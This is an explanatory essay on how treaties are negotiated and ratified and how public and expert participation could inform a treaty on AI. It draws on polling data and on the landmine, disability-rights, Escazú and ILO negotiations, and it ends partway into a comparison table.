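# Democratic and expert-informed treaty processes for governing artificial intelligence

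## How is a treaty made, and who normally takes part?

A treaty is a written agreement between states that is binding under international law. Diplomats negotiate the text on instructions from their governments, and each state then decides whether to accept it. A democratic and expert-informed treaty process leaves that decision with states but gives the public and independent experts a real part in the rest of the process.

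No binding global treaty on artificial intelligence (AI) exists as of December 2026, though the Council of Europe, a regional organisation, has produced an AI convention. On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a multilateral framework on AI risks and urged states to develop it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

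The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), itself a treaty, contains most of the general rules for making treaties. It defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation", so a treaty may also be called a "convention" or a "protocol".

### Getting to a text

Before negotiations begin, somebody has to persuade governments that a problem needs a treaty. Anyone can take part in this stage, called agenda-setting. Scientists can publish and campaigns can lobby, but a government or an international body has to put the issue forward. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, pushed for a treaty on the law of treaties. A committee of the General Assembly discussed the Commission's report, and on 5 December 1966 the Assembly decided to convene a conference, with sessions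 in early 1968 and early 1969 (United Nations, 2008).

That decision was a negotiating mandate, by which states open talks and set what the talks must produce, by when and under which rules. Only states adopt the mandate, but outsiders have good reason to lobby over its wording, because groups that join later have to argue within its limits. In 2022 the UN Environment Assembly told a negotiating committee to develop a global, legally binding instrument on plastic pollution, covering everything from production to disposal, according to Stakeholder Forum, an organisation that works on public participation at the UN. The same mandate opened the talks to relevant stakeholders, within UN rules, the news agency IPS reports. States therefore settled the instrument's legal force, its scope and the basis on which non-governmental groups could ask to take part in one document.

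Government delegates draft the treaty, usually under a chair who turns their proposals into successive versions of a text. A head of state, head of government or foreign minister can act for a country without having to prove their authority. Most other people need either accreditation to the conference or "full powers", a document that names them as the state's representative for a given act. Outsiders can attend as observers, whose rights vary widely. They can also advise or join a delegation, which may get them closer to the bargaining, but they then take part on the government's terms.

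### Consensus or a vote

Adoption fixes the wording of the treaty but does not yet bind anyone. By default, article 9 of the Vienna Convention requires the consent of every state that took part in drawing up the text. At an international conference, two-thirds of the states present and voting are enough, unless the same majority chooses a different rule. Treaties negotiated inside the UN are usually adopted by a resolution of a body such as the General Assembly, according to the Samoa Ombudsman's *NHRI Infosheet 22 Key definitions* (2022). The Vienna Convention itself was adopted with 79 states in favour and 1 against, according to the American Society of International Law's reprint, *Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969).

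Many negotiations work by consensus instead of voting, so a text passes only if no participating state formally objects. A single government can block a text by objecting, though one that dislikes it may stay silent and let it through. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, which run on consensus, ended in November 2026 with a softened agreement to keep talking for two more years, according to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

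States accept a consensus rule mainly because a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. A majority can outvote a reluctant power at the conference but cannot make it join afterwards, so the result may be a strong text without the one country whose conduct it was supposed to change. However, a strong text among willing states may be worth more than a weak one that every state can accept. Which is better depends on the subject, and absent states matter more if the activity can move to a country outside the treaty.

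Some treaties combine consensus with voting. The High Seas Treaty, a 2023 agreement on marine life beyond national waters, requires its parties to make every effort to decide by consensus and lets them vote if that fails. China restated the consensus duty in a declaration when it ratified the treaty, according to Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database.

States can more readily outvote one another on texts that are not binding, such as most General Assembly resolutions, as well as summit declarations and voluntary codes. These texts can shape expectations and prepare the ground for a treaty, but a state that ignores one breaks no treaty obligation. On 25 November 2026 a UN committee approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, over objections from the United States and the European Union, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves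 AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The votes in favour were 58 per cent of the total excluding abstentions, which UN practice does not count, and would have fallen short of the two-thirds majority for adopting a treaty at a conference.

### From text to obligation

Once states have adopted a text, each government decides whether to sign. Signing most multilateral treaties does not make a state a party, meaning a state that has formally accepted the treaty and for which it is in force. But under article 18 of the Vienna Convention, a signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party.

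Ratification is the step by which a state binds itself to a treaty it has signed. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012), the time between signing and ratification lets governments seek approval at home and pass any laws they need. Who has to approve depends on the country's constitution. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators present must approve. To be bound, the government must then deposit a formal document with the treaty's depositary, often the UN Secretary-General. A state that never signed can usually join later in a single step, called accession.

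The public has the clearest democratic control at this stage, because elected representatives can refuse to approve the treaty. However, they cannot change the finished text, and generally no deadline forces them to decide. LSE's *What was the need for the BBNJ Agreement* lists 145 signatories and 89 parties to the High Seas Treaty in May 2026, so at least 56 governments had signed but not yet become parties.

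A state can sometimes accept most but not all of a treaty by making a reservation, a unilateral statement on signing or joining that excludes or modifies the legal effect of certain provisions for that state. Article 19 of the Vienna Convention allows a reservation unless the treaty forbids it, the treaty permits only specified reservations that do not include it, or it is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. Other states normally have twelve months to object. Reservations bring in countries that would otherwise stay out, but countries' obligations then differ. The statute of the International Criminal Court and the Kyoto Protocol on climate change allow no reservations.

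A treaty enters into force when it meets the condition written into it. If the text is silent, it has to wait for every state that negotiated it. The thresholds in the Treaty Handbook show how much room the drafters have:

| Treaty | What had to happen before it took effect |
| --- | --- |
| Refugee protocol, 1967 | Six states accede |
| International Criminal Court statute, 1998 | Sixty states join, then a wait of about two months |
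| Nuclear test ban treaty, 1996 | Every state on a named list ratifies, then 180 days pass |
| Tropical timber agreement, 2006 | Enough producers and consumers join, measured partly by their share of votes and of imports |

Naming the states that must join keeps a treaty from taking effect without the states that matter most, but it also lets any one of them delay it. The timber formula is looser. The drafters of an AI treaty could adapt it by counting shares of computing power instead of timber imports, though they would have to agree on how to measure those shares.

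### After entry into force

Many treaties set up regular meetings of the parties, which review how the treaty is working and take further decisions. Only the parties can decide, under rules of procedure they adopt themselves, but outsiders are often most numerous at these meetings. According to Wold and Mering (2016), in *Transparency and Observer Participation in International Agreements*, ten thousand people from hundreds of governmental, intergovernmental and non-governmental bodies regularly attend meetings of the climate regime.

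Parties can also amend a treaty, though less easily than a parliament amends a law. Unless the treaty says otherwise, an amendment binds only the parties that accept it, so two versions can be in force at the same time. Some treaties speed up the process by letting an amendment take effect after a set period if no party objects.

A framework convention is designed to deal with the same difficulty. States first agree on general duties and institutions, and leave detailed limits to later protocols. The ozone convention of 1985 led to the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which controls particular chemicals, and the climate convention of 1992 led to the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. This approach is attractive for a technology that changes quickly, because negotiators need not settle every number at the start. However, each protocol needs its own round of ratification, and a state can join the framework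 without joining the protocols that set the limits.

Under articles 54 and 56 of the Vienna Convention, a state may withdraw from a treaty as the treaty provides or with the consent of all the other parties. If the treaty has no exit clause, a state may withdraw only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and must give at least twelve months' notice. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends only four months' notice for a treaty capping the computing power used to train an AI system. Finke reasons that the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took around four months, so parties could leave in time if a country outside the treaty began to catch up. Four months is at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a sample of 86 international agreements. A shorter notice period may make governments more willing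 to join, but it also gives the remaining parties less time to persuade a departing one to stay.

The process tends to be slow, but the longest delay can come at different stages. The Vienna Convention took about two and a half years from mandate to adoption, then more than ten to enter into force. Governments discussed the High Seas Treaty for nearly two decades before adopting it on 19 June 2023, and it entered into force on 17 January 2026, 120 days after the sixtieth ratification, according to IISD's *BBNJ Agreement Enters into Force*. The first meeting of its parties is scheduled for 11 to 22 January 2027, according to the United Nations timetable.

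### What an observer may do

An observer is a participant admitted to talks without a vote. The UN Charter anticipates some role for observers. Article 71 provides for consultation with non-governmental organisations, as the American Branch of the International Law Association, ABILA (2025), stresses in a proposal for the treaty talks on crimes against humanity. The details differ from body to body, so "observers took part" can describe very different levels of involvement. The possible rights can be ranked from least to most extensive.

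1. Attend. Under the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, observers may come to the public or open sessions, according to WHO FCTC's *Observers to the Conference of the Parties*. They have no such right once the parties close the doors.
2. See drafts. A seat is of limited use to someone who has not read the text under discussion. The UN Charter obliges states to register their treaties so that the UN can publish them, a rule meant to help end secret diplomacy, but it covers concluded treaties and not drafts.
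3. Speak. At the tobacco meetings observers speak only after the parties, under the rule that GI-ESCR's *Focused Comparative Research on Participation Modalities at the UNFCITC* reproduces. At the World Intellectual Property Organization they need the chair's invitation.
4. Propose text. The same intellectual property rules bar observers from submitting proposals, amendments or motions, as APBREBES (2024), a civil society network on plant breeding, sets out. The usual way round is to find a government willing to put the wording forward as its own.
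5. Vote. Observers do not get this far. A state attending as an observer may come close: some do negotiate in practice, although they take no part in the final decision, according to InforMEA's *Environmental Governance*.

GI-ESCR's *Draft Treaty Language on Stakeholder Participation* models its rule for admitting organisations on the climate convention, under which a qualified organisation can take part unless a set share of the parties objects. This prevents a single government from excluding a group it dislikes, as it could if every party had to agree.

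### What "democratic" and "expert-informed" mean here

People who call for a democratic treaty process can mean quite different things by it.

One meaning of a democratic treaty process is accountability through governments and parliaments. Delegates answer to ministers, who answer to voters, and a parliament may make the final decision on ratification. This is the only version with legal power, but it is indirect, tends to come late, and does nothing for people whose governments do not hold free elections.

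Another is participation by organised groups, through the observer rights above or through a multi-stakeholder process, in which companies, civil society and researchers join governments. Civil society means organised groups outside government and business, such as charities, unions and campaigns. ABILA argues for including victims' associations and affected communities as well as professional organisations, because they have direct experience that diplomats lack. But nobody elected these groups, and some represent business. Wold and Mering count business organisations among the observers at environmental meetings.

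The third is deliberation by ordinary citizens, typically in a citizens' assembly, where people chosen by lottery hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. The Vienna Convention gives such a body no role, so its conclusions reach the negotiators only if states agree to receive them. If delegates negotiate a treaty in private and a hundred parliaments then approve it, the process is democratic only in the sense of accountability. Talks attended by a thousand campaigners may involve wide participation and still leave most of the public unheard.

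A treaty process is expert-informed when people with relevant knowledge, who do not speak for a government or a company with a stake in the outcome, assess the facts negotiators rely on. They may do this through a scientific panel, which is a standing group of experts appointed to assess evidence for governments, or at an earlier stage of the process, as the International Law Commission did. For AI, the disputed facts include what the most capable systems can do and whether an inspector could detect a breach of a proposed limit. Experts can narrow disagreement on such points, but how much risk to accept and who should bear the burden of reducing it are political choices even when the evidence is good.

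## Why give the public a say in a treaty on AI?

The law of treaties does not require governments to consult the public before they negotiate, so supporters of consultation have to justify it on other grounds. Their main arguments are that a treaty would affect everyone, that voters have little control over diplomats, that ordinary people know things negotiators do not, and that parliaments will more readily ratify a treaty negotiated in public view. These arguments are independent, and some are much stronger than others.

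### The arguments and their premises

One argument starts from what philosophers call the all-affected principle, that people deserve some say in decisions that significantly affect their lives. The argument's other premise is that a treaty on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, would significantly affect nearly everyone, including people in countries that build no such systems. Those people would therefore deserve a say too. Panellists at a UN meeting on AI governance in July 2026 appealed to a similar idea when they called for affected communities, including children and young people, to have "a meaningful voice", according to ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*.

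The principle sets no obvious limit on who gets a say, though. If AI affects everyone, the principle seems to require a world electorate, which nobody knows how to organise. It also gives no guidance on how much weight each person should have. *Case for a much more Inclusive and Democratic Treaty-Making for AI*, a campaign text from 2024, proposes an assembly whose votes depend on population and GDP, partly because three billion people are illiterate or lack internet access. Counting GDP gives rich countries extra votes, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that being affected is what matters. It is easier to defend a more modest version, in which affected people have a claim to a hearing and a reasoned answer but not necessarily to a vote.

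The argument from delegation is that voters influence treaty negotiators only indirectly. Voters elect a parliament or president, ministers instruct officials, and officials instruct the diplomats who negotiate the treaty. If each step passes on only part of what voters want, and voters rarely punish a government over a treaty, the diplomats have little reason to act on voters' views. Public input into the negotiating mandate or the draft would bring those views to the diplomats more directly.

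There is some evidence of a gap between voters and policy. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between hypothetical proposals for regulating AI. US respondents preferred safety to innovation and government authority to self-regulation by companies, whereas US policy, as Lundgren and Tallberg describe it, emphasises innovation and leaves more to the market. This gap fits the argument for giving the public a say, but it may exist because voters care more about other issues at election time. Respondents with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety less strongly than others. Senior diplomats presumably belong to that group, so their instincts may be a poor guide to what the public wants.

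A third argument is that rules work better when their drafters know how a technology helps and harms people in practice. Some of that knowledge belongs to people who live with the technology, such as warehouse workers whose shifts are set by an algorithm. This is a good reason to consult them about AI in workplaces or public services, but a weaker reason to consult them on how much computing power a training run may use. *Civil society in global environmental governance* (Bernauer and Betzold, 2012) also raises a broader objection about environmental talks, which is that weak agreements often result from a lack of political will rather than a lack of information.

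Finally, participation might make ratification easier. Groups that attend the meetings can explain the treaty at home, and legislators may find it easier to approve something their constituents understand. Koubi, Mohrenberg and Bernauer (2020), in *Ratification of Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, tested the link between participation and ratification on 178 treaties and 154 countries from 1950 to 2011. When a treaty gave non-state groups, including businesses, access to the meetings of its parties, an average country's chance of ratifying it in a given year was about 3 percentage points higher. The estimated gap between treaties with the weakest and the strongest access was about 30 points over five years.

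Koubi and colleagues controlled for many features of treaties and countries, but governments may still give groups more access to treaties they already expect to be popular. The access they measured also applies to meetings held under a finished treaty, so the result is only indirect evidence about negotiations. The range of groups that could attend and the permanence of their access seemed to matter, but giving them deeper rights made no clear difference. This suggests that groups help mainly by supplying and spreading information, and less by making a treaty seem more democratic.

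### Three kinds of legitimacy

Legitimacy can mean that an institution deserves its authority, or that people believe it does. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf identified two ways the European Union might deserve its authority. Input legitimacy comes from participation by the people, and output legitimacy from solving problems for them. Vivien Schmidt, another EU scholar, later added throughput legitimacy, which concerns the process between input and output. It depends on whether decision-makers work openly and competently, answer for what they do, and listen to those who want to be heard.

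For an AI treaty, input would mean that citizens help shape what governments ask for. Throughput would mean that negotiators publish drafts and explain why they rejected a proposal, and output would mean that the treaty reduces the danger. In Schmidt's view, good throughput cannot make up for bad input or output, but corrupt or secretive throughput can discredit both. A government that holds a large consultation and then ignores it risks discrediting both.

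Results are an awkward basis for public support of a treaty against catastrophic risks, though some governments may prefer to rely on them alone. There is some polling evidence for that approach. Rockefeller Foundation's *Demanding Results* (2025), a poll of 36,405 people in 34 countries, found people far less likely to support more international cooperation if it does not benefit them directly. But if the treaty works, no disaster happens, and the public cannot easily tell whether the treaty prevented one or none was coming. Before ratification, when governments need public support, there are no results yet, so people can judge only the text and how negotiators arrived at it.

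### What the sceptics say

Robert Dahl, a leading theorist of democracy, doubted in *Can International Organizations be Democratic?* (1999) that the public could control international organizations. As a political unit grows, each citizen has less influence over it and must delegate more. Dahl argued that even in established democracies, citizens have little control over foreign policy, because it is remote from their lives and hard to follow. He expected international bodies to do worse, so he thought it more honest to regard them as systems of bargaining between elites and to count the loss to democracy against them.

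Dahl is probably right that no treaty process will give ordinary people control. But a say is less than control, and if bargaining elites will write the treaty anyway, his objection is no reason to let them do it unobserved. The objection is stronger against an international organisation with standing powers over AI than against a treaty that each parliament can still reject.

Andrew Moravcsik raised nearly the opposite objection in *Is there a 'Democratic Deficit' in World Politics?* (2004). Moravcsik argued that critics should compare international bodies with real democracies, which also leave many decisions to courts, central banks and technical agencies, rather than with an ideal democracy. In Moravcsik's view, elected governments tightly control what the EU does, which makes it accountable enough, and new channels for participation will not attract many people if the issues do not interest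 them.

This is a serious argument for countries with free elections, but it does not apply to China, whose government would have to join any effective limit on frontier AI. The point about interest also looks weaker for AI than for the technical subjects that occupy much of the EU's time, because 74 per cent of likely US voters expect AI to become a more important political issue, according to AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). And although a parliament can rewrite the law that governs its central bank, it cannot rewrite a treaty alone.

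A third group of sceptics accepts that the public should have a voice but doubts that organised groups supply it. Bernauer and Betzold note that many non-governmental organisations lack democratic legitimacy. Voters cannot remove their leaders, and some organisations pursue narrow interests or make decisions in private. The usual reply is that these groups have no vote, so governments can judge them by the quality of their evidence. That works if outsiders can see who funds them, but it justifies treating them as advisers, not as representatives of the public. Citizens' assemblies, whose members are chosen by lottery, are partly an attempt to avoid this problem.

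### What the experiments measured

Researchers can test whether participation makes people more willing to accept a treaty. *Effects of civil society involvement on popular legitimacy of global environmental governance* (Bernauer and Gampfer, 2013) reports three survey experiments on climate talks, with participants from an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Gampfer's summary describes the experiments.

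In the first, participants filled a five-seat national delegation, and most chose two or three officials and two or three people from civil society. In the second, one group saw a delegation of officials only, and another saw one that also included an environmental group, a scientific institution and a business association. The two groups gave almost the same ratings for transparency, representation and likely effectiveness. In the third, participants rated a delegation and then learned that its membership would change the following year. Ratings fell sharply when people from outside government were to leave and rose substantially when such outsiders were to join. People seem to react more to a change in outsiders' access than to how much access they have. If the same holds for AI, a government would do itself particular harm by inviting outsiders in at the start and excluding them once the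 bargaining becomes difficult.

In *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019) compared procedure with performance. In late 2016 they surveyed about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States. Some read one favourable sentence about an international body, for example that the UN "holds its meetings about military conflicts in public", while a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated their confidence in the body from 0 to 10.

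| Quality | What the sentence described | Rise in confidence (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Democratic performance | Good effects on democracy within countries | 0.53 |
| Technocratic procedure | Efficient decision-making | 0.46 |
| Democratic procedure | Open decision-making | 0.43 |
| Fair performance | Equal sharing of benefits | 0.38 |
| Technocratic performance | Effective problem-solving | 0.37 |
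| Fair procedure | An equal say in decisions | 0.26 |

All six effects were statistically significant, so neither procedure nor performance alone explains legitimacy. The effects were modest, at about half a point or less. The experiment tested transparency as its democratic procedure, not participation, so it does not show that people trust a body more because citizens took part. Results also differed by subject. On security, only the two democratic qualities had a significant effect, and on climate, none of the qualities did. Dellmuth and colleagues suggest that people may set higher standards for bodies with more power to bind states. If so, people would expect more of the procedures of an AI organisation that could halt a training run than of one that only publishes reports.

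Koubi and colleagues cite two less encouraging studies from 2015, in which people's view of an international organisation did not seem to depend on whether it represented their interests.

None of these experiments concerned AI. They also couldn't show whether participation improves a treaty, because they measured people's confidence after giving them a sentence or two about a delegation or an organisation. A treaty with useless inspection rules could score higher than an effective one just because its negotiators met in public. Evidence about quality has to come from treaties that governments have negotiated.

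### What people tell pollsters

Supporters of an AI treaty often say that the public is already on their side. In 2025, public figures from across US politics signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and scientific consensus that it is safe, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. Polls can measure that buy-in, but campaigners commissioned several of them.

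ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, worked with the polling company YouGov on its *2025 Poll Results* (2025). The Future of Life Institute published *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) and released the poll together with the call for a prohibition. The AI Policy Institute, a research and polling group, printed its full questions in *AI Toplines* (2026). Fox News had a Democratic and a Republican firm jointly run the poll that Balara reports in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026).

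| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ControlAI, January 2025 | 2,344 UK adults | Prohibit AI that could "become smarter-than-human" | 60% support |
| Future of Life Institute, September to October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | How developers should proceed with superhuman AI | 64% say not until it is safe and controllable, or never |
| Fox News, in Balara, May 2026 | 1,002 US registered voters | Coordinate with other countries on AI regulation or act independently | 51% coordinate, 49% act independently |
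| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely US voters | The US "working with other countries on shared safety standards for advanced AI" | 55% support, 26% oppose |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Same | A temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Same | The same ban, or mandatory "regulatory guardrails" | 21% ban, 66% guardrails |

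Only the Fox News question and the one on shared standards are about cooperation between countries, and neither mentions a binding treaty. The other questions are about what governments or companies should do, and respondents may well have taken them to be about their own country.

Respondents to Lundgren and Tallberg's December 2025 survey preferred international to national rules overall, but only by about 3 percentage points, compared with 12 points for preferring safety to innovation. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international rules. Support for international rules was weakest in the two countries that matter most to a treaty, with Americans having no clear preference and Chinese respondents preferring national rules.

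*Mass Politics of Global AI Governance* (Gallego, Kuo and Raviv) reports a 2024 survey of 45,135 people in six countries, including China and the United States. Respondents preferred agreements with many member countries and with the UN leading the drafting. But they could choose only among international agreements, so the survey shows which kind they prefer and reveals little about how much they want one. Rivalry is a further obstacle, as *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* (Li, 2026) found that Americans and Chinese each trust their own government most on AI and the rival government least.

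### Why a poll is not a considered judgement

People usually answer a poll within seconds, often on a subject they have barely thought about, and face no consequences if they are wrong. The AI Policy Institute's results show how much their answers depend on the options offered. Support for a temporary ban was 63 per cent when the alternative was no regulation and 21 per cent when the alternative was mandatory safeguards, although the ban was described in almost the same words both times. A campaigner could accurately quote either figure.

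People also support proposals that contradict each other. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the full report of the Future of Life Institute's poll, shows that 52 per cent of respondents who work in AI supported unrestricted development. But the most popular approach in that group was heavily regulated development, so some must have supported both.

Sponsors can also overstate a poll's results. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* quotes the institute's president as saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll found that 5 per cent wanted superhuman AI as quickly as possible, but the other 95 per cent included people who were content with normal commercial development or had no settled view.

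Many people may have no opinion for a poll to measure. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) asked 2,000 US adults whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI. The most common answer was "none of the above", although 78 per cent had rated oversight of the most capable systems at 6 or higher out of 10. Respondents wanted oversight but did not know who should provide it, a question that a treaty would have to settle.

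A considered judgement needs accurate information, the best arguments on each side and time to weigh them, preferably in discussion with people who disagree. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a survey that met some of these conditions. Researchers at the University of Maryland gave 1,202 US adults a briefing and arguments for and against a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, which can fire without human control. Experts from both sides had checked the material. Majorities of 60 to 64 per cent found the arguments against the treaty convincing, but 74 per cent still wanted the United States to work for a ban and an international agency to enforce it.

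The Maryland respondents had read the objections before they answered, so their answers are better evidence than a quick poll. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States, and called opinion on military AI "conditionally permissive", so the Maryland result does not mean that Americans reject military AI in general. The Maryland respondents also read alone, could not question the experts, and never had to defend their view to someone who would be worse off if it became policy.

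## What happened when other treaty talks let outsiders in?

People from outside government had a different role in each of four sets of treaty talks: those on the landmine ban, the disability rights convention, an environmental agreement in Latin America, and the labour treaties of the International Labour Organization (ILO).

### The landmine ban

By the mid-1990s, talks on landmines under a UN weapons convention had produced only modest limits. Every state had to agree, and the states that used mines most would not, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). In October 1996, Canada hosted a conference in Ottawa on a stronger approach. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, closed it by inviting all governments to return before the end of 1997 to sign a complete ban on anti-personnel mines. The invitation surprised the governments attending, and only about 50 supported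 a ban then, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross's history *An international ban on anti-personnel mines*.

This moved the talks out of the consensus forum. Austria wrote the drafts, and in June 1997 154 states attended a follow-up meeting in Brussels, where 97 of them signed a declaration in favour of a treaty, according to the website of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention. The final negotiation took place in Oslo that September. Velin (1997), in *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process*, counted 90 states as full participants and another 32 as observers.

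The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of non-governmental organisations (NGOs), was also an observer. It could speak, and it objected strenuously to an article that lets states keep some mines for training without a fixed upper limit, but the article stayed in the treaty. Other campaigners had more success from inside government delegations. Australia, Austria, Canada and the Netherlands each included at least one NGO representative, and some of them negotiated the article on international assistance on their governments' behalf. That article obliges every party "in a position to do so" to help mine victims, which several negotiators considered revolutionary. Brazil and other governments also wanted strong wording on assistance, so the NGO representatives were not solely responsible for the result.

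The rules in Oslo allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority. The conference never voted, but the possibility of a vote shaped the bargaining. Cornwell (1997) reported in *War*, an article for the *Independent*, that the United States wanted a nine-year grace period and an exemption for Korea. African states made up about a third of the participants, enough to deny such concessions a two-thirds majority. The United States obtained a 24-hour pause for consultations, failed to find enough support and withdrew. According to the ICRC's *Oslo Diplomatic Conference on an international total ban on anti-personnel landmines*, the conference adopted the text on 18 September 1997. That was less than a year after Axworthy's invitation, and the treaty entered into force in March 1999.

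The United States, China and Russia never joined the treaty. Delegates in Oslo told Velin that weakening the text enough to satisfy the Americans would still not have attracted the Chinese or the Russians. The treaty has still achieved a lot among its members. Global Rift, drawing on the campaign's own monitoring, reports that 94 countries have finished destroying their stockpiles, which held more than 55 million mines, and that the number of states with mined land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024.

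Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Mine Ban Treaty in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed in early 2026. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) describes this as the largest exit from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. All five countries border Russia and gave its invasion of Ukraine as their reason. Velin's list shows that all but Poland were only observers in Oslo, which could also mean that states are less likely to leave treaties they helped write, but the invasion is a simpler explanation.

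### The disability rights convention

The UN General Assembly set up a committee on a disability convention in December 2001. In June 2003 the committee asked a working group of 27 governments, 12 NGOs and one national human rights institution to prepare a first draft, according to the National Council on Disability's *Update on the UN Convention on the Rights of People with Disabilities* (2004). Governments held just over two-thirds of the 40 seats. The United Nations' *Working Group on Disability Convention Adopts Draft Text* (2004) gives the same totals but names only 11 of the 12 NGOs. Many of the NGOs were organisations of disabled people, such as the World Blind Union and the World Federation of the Deaf.

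These groups took part in the drafting. A small group separately discussed the difficult concept of "reasonable accommodation", meaning the adjustments that an employer or school, for example, must make so that a disabled person can take part. The chair asked an NGO, Rehabilitation International, to report the outcome to everyone else. This comes from the daily notes in Landmine Survivors Network's *UN Convention on the Rights of People with Disabilities* (2004). The network was a member of the working group, so this is a participant's account.

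The group met for ten working days in January 2004 and adopted a draft by consensus, which became the basis for negotiation among states. The NGOs could no longer decide anything, but they had influenced the text when this was easiest, because anyone who disliked a passage now had to get it changed. The amendments governments proposed, together with a list of newly accredited NGOs, fill 68 pages of a report by the United Nations (2004). It is hard to tell which of the surviving words came from the NGOs and which from the 27 governments in the group.

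The General Assembly adopted the convention in December 2006, five years after creating the committee, and the convention entered into force in May 2008. The United States, which had no seat in the working group, signed in 2009, but the Senate vote in 2012 fell short of the two-thirds needed for ratification. China, India and Russia all had seats in the group and later became parties. Including outsiders in the drafting group did not stop those three powers from joining, at least on a subject that did not threaten their security.

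### The Escazú Agreement

The Escazú Agreement is a treaty among Latin American and Caribbean countries on the public's rights to get environmental information, to take part in environmental decisions and to seek justice when those rights are denied. In November 2014 the public could nominate representatives to the negotiating committee, according to *Call for elections and submission of candidacies for representatives of the public* (2026) from ECLAC, the UN's economic commission for the region and the agreement's secretariat. The representatives could speak in the talks but had no vote.

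The committee finished the *Regional Agreement on Access to Information, Participation and Justice in Environmental Matters* (United Nations, 2018) at its ninth meeting, on 4 March 2018. This was a little over three years after the invitation to the public, and the treaty entered into force in April 2021.

The representatives' clearest lasting effect was on the rules for running the treaty, which made their role permanent. At the first meeting of the parties in April 2022, Bolivia proposed removing the public from the treaty's board, and participation became the main dispute of the three-day event, according to Mongabay's *Citizen participation a key achievement at the first COP* (2022). Environmental activists, youth groups and Indigenous representatives had come in large numbers, and the public kept its place. As ECLAC's *Who are the representatives of the public of the Escazú Agreement?*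 explains, one elected representative now sits on the board and can speak but not vote, and the representatives share two seats at the main table, from which they can submit proposals.

These representatives have a better claim to speak for the public than most observers because they were elected, but the claim is still modest. Only people who had joined an official register by a set date could vote in 2022, according to ECLAC's *Meet the new elected representatives of the public for the Escazú Agreement* (2022), and they were probably far more interested in the environment than average. The six winners serve unpaid alongside other jobs. They say in Dialogue Earth's *The Escazú Agreement is a powerful promise yet to be fulfilled* that they have sometimes used their own money to attend summits and that they "do not replace the public".

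Several important countries were slow to join. Brazil and Colombia had signed the treaty but were not yet parties when they attended the third meeting of the parties in 2024. Costa Rica, which hosted the last round of talks, was not among the parties present, according to ECLAC's meeting report.

### The International Labour Organization

At the ILO, people from outside government vote on treaties. Each member state sends two delegates for its government, one for employers and one for workers to the annual conference. The *Constitution of the International Labour Organisation* has every delegate vote individually, so a country's worker delegate can vote against its government. The rule dates from the organisation's founding in 1919.

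Governments formally nominate all four delegates, so without safeguards they could pick employer and worker delegates who would side with them. The constitution has three safeguards. A government must choose the employer and worker delegates in agreement with the country's most representative organisations, if there are any. The conference can refuse to admit a delegate by a two-thirds vote if it decides the nomination broke this rule. And if a government names only one of the two, that person may speak but not vote, so a government cannot strengthen the employers' side by leaving the workers' seat empty.

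A new convention needs two-thirds of the votes cast. With a full turnout, governments have half the votes and employers and workers a quarter each. Governments therefore cannot adopt a convention alone, but with either employers or workers they have three-quarters of the votes and can outvote the remaining group.

In June 2026 the International Labour Conference adopted Convention 193, on work arranged through digital platforms such as delivery apps, by 406 votes to 8 with 36 abstentions. It includes binding rules on algorithmic management, meaning the use of software to direct workers, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). Co-op News' *International Labour Conference adopts first convention on decent work* reports that the conference had decided to develop a convention only a year earlier. But *Historic victory for platform workers*, by the ITF,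 an international federation of transport unions, describes more than eight years of campaigning before the vote. The vote count does not show how much influence workers had compared with employers or governments.

Employers and workers have no vote on ratification. The United States has ratified only a small share of the organisation's conventions, so giving outsiders a vote at the conference does not guarantee that governments will ratify the result. It is too early to know which states will stay outside Convention 193.

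### The four cases side by side

The table gives the highest right that outsiders held in each case, on the ladder that runs from attending to voting.

| Talks | Outsiders | Highest right | Time to adopted text | States outside |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
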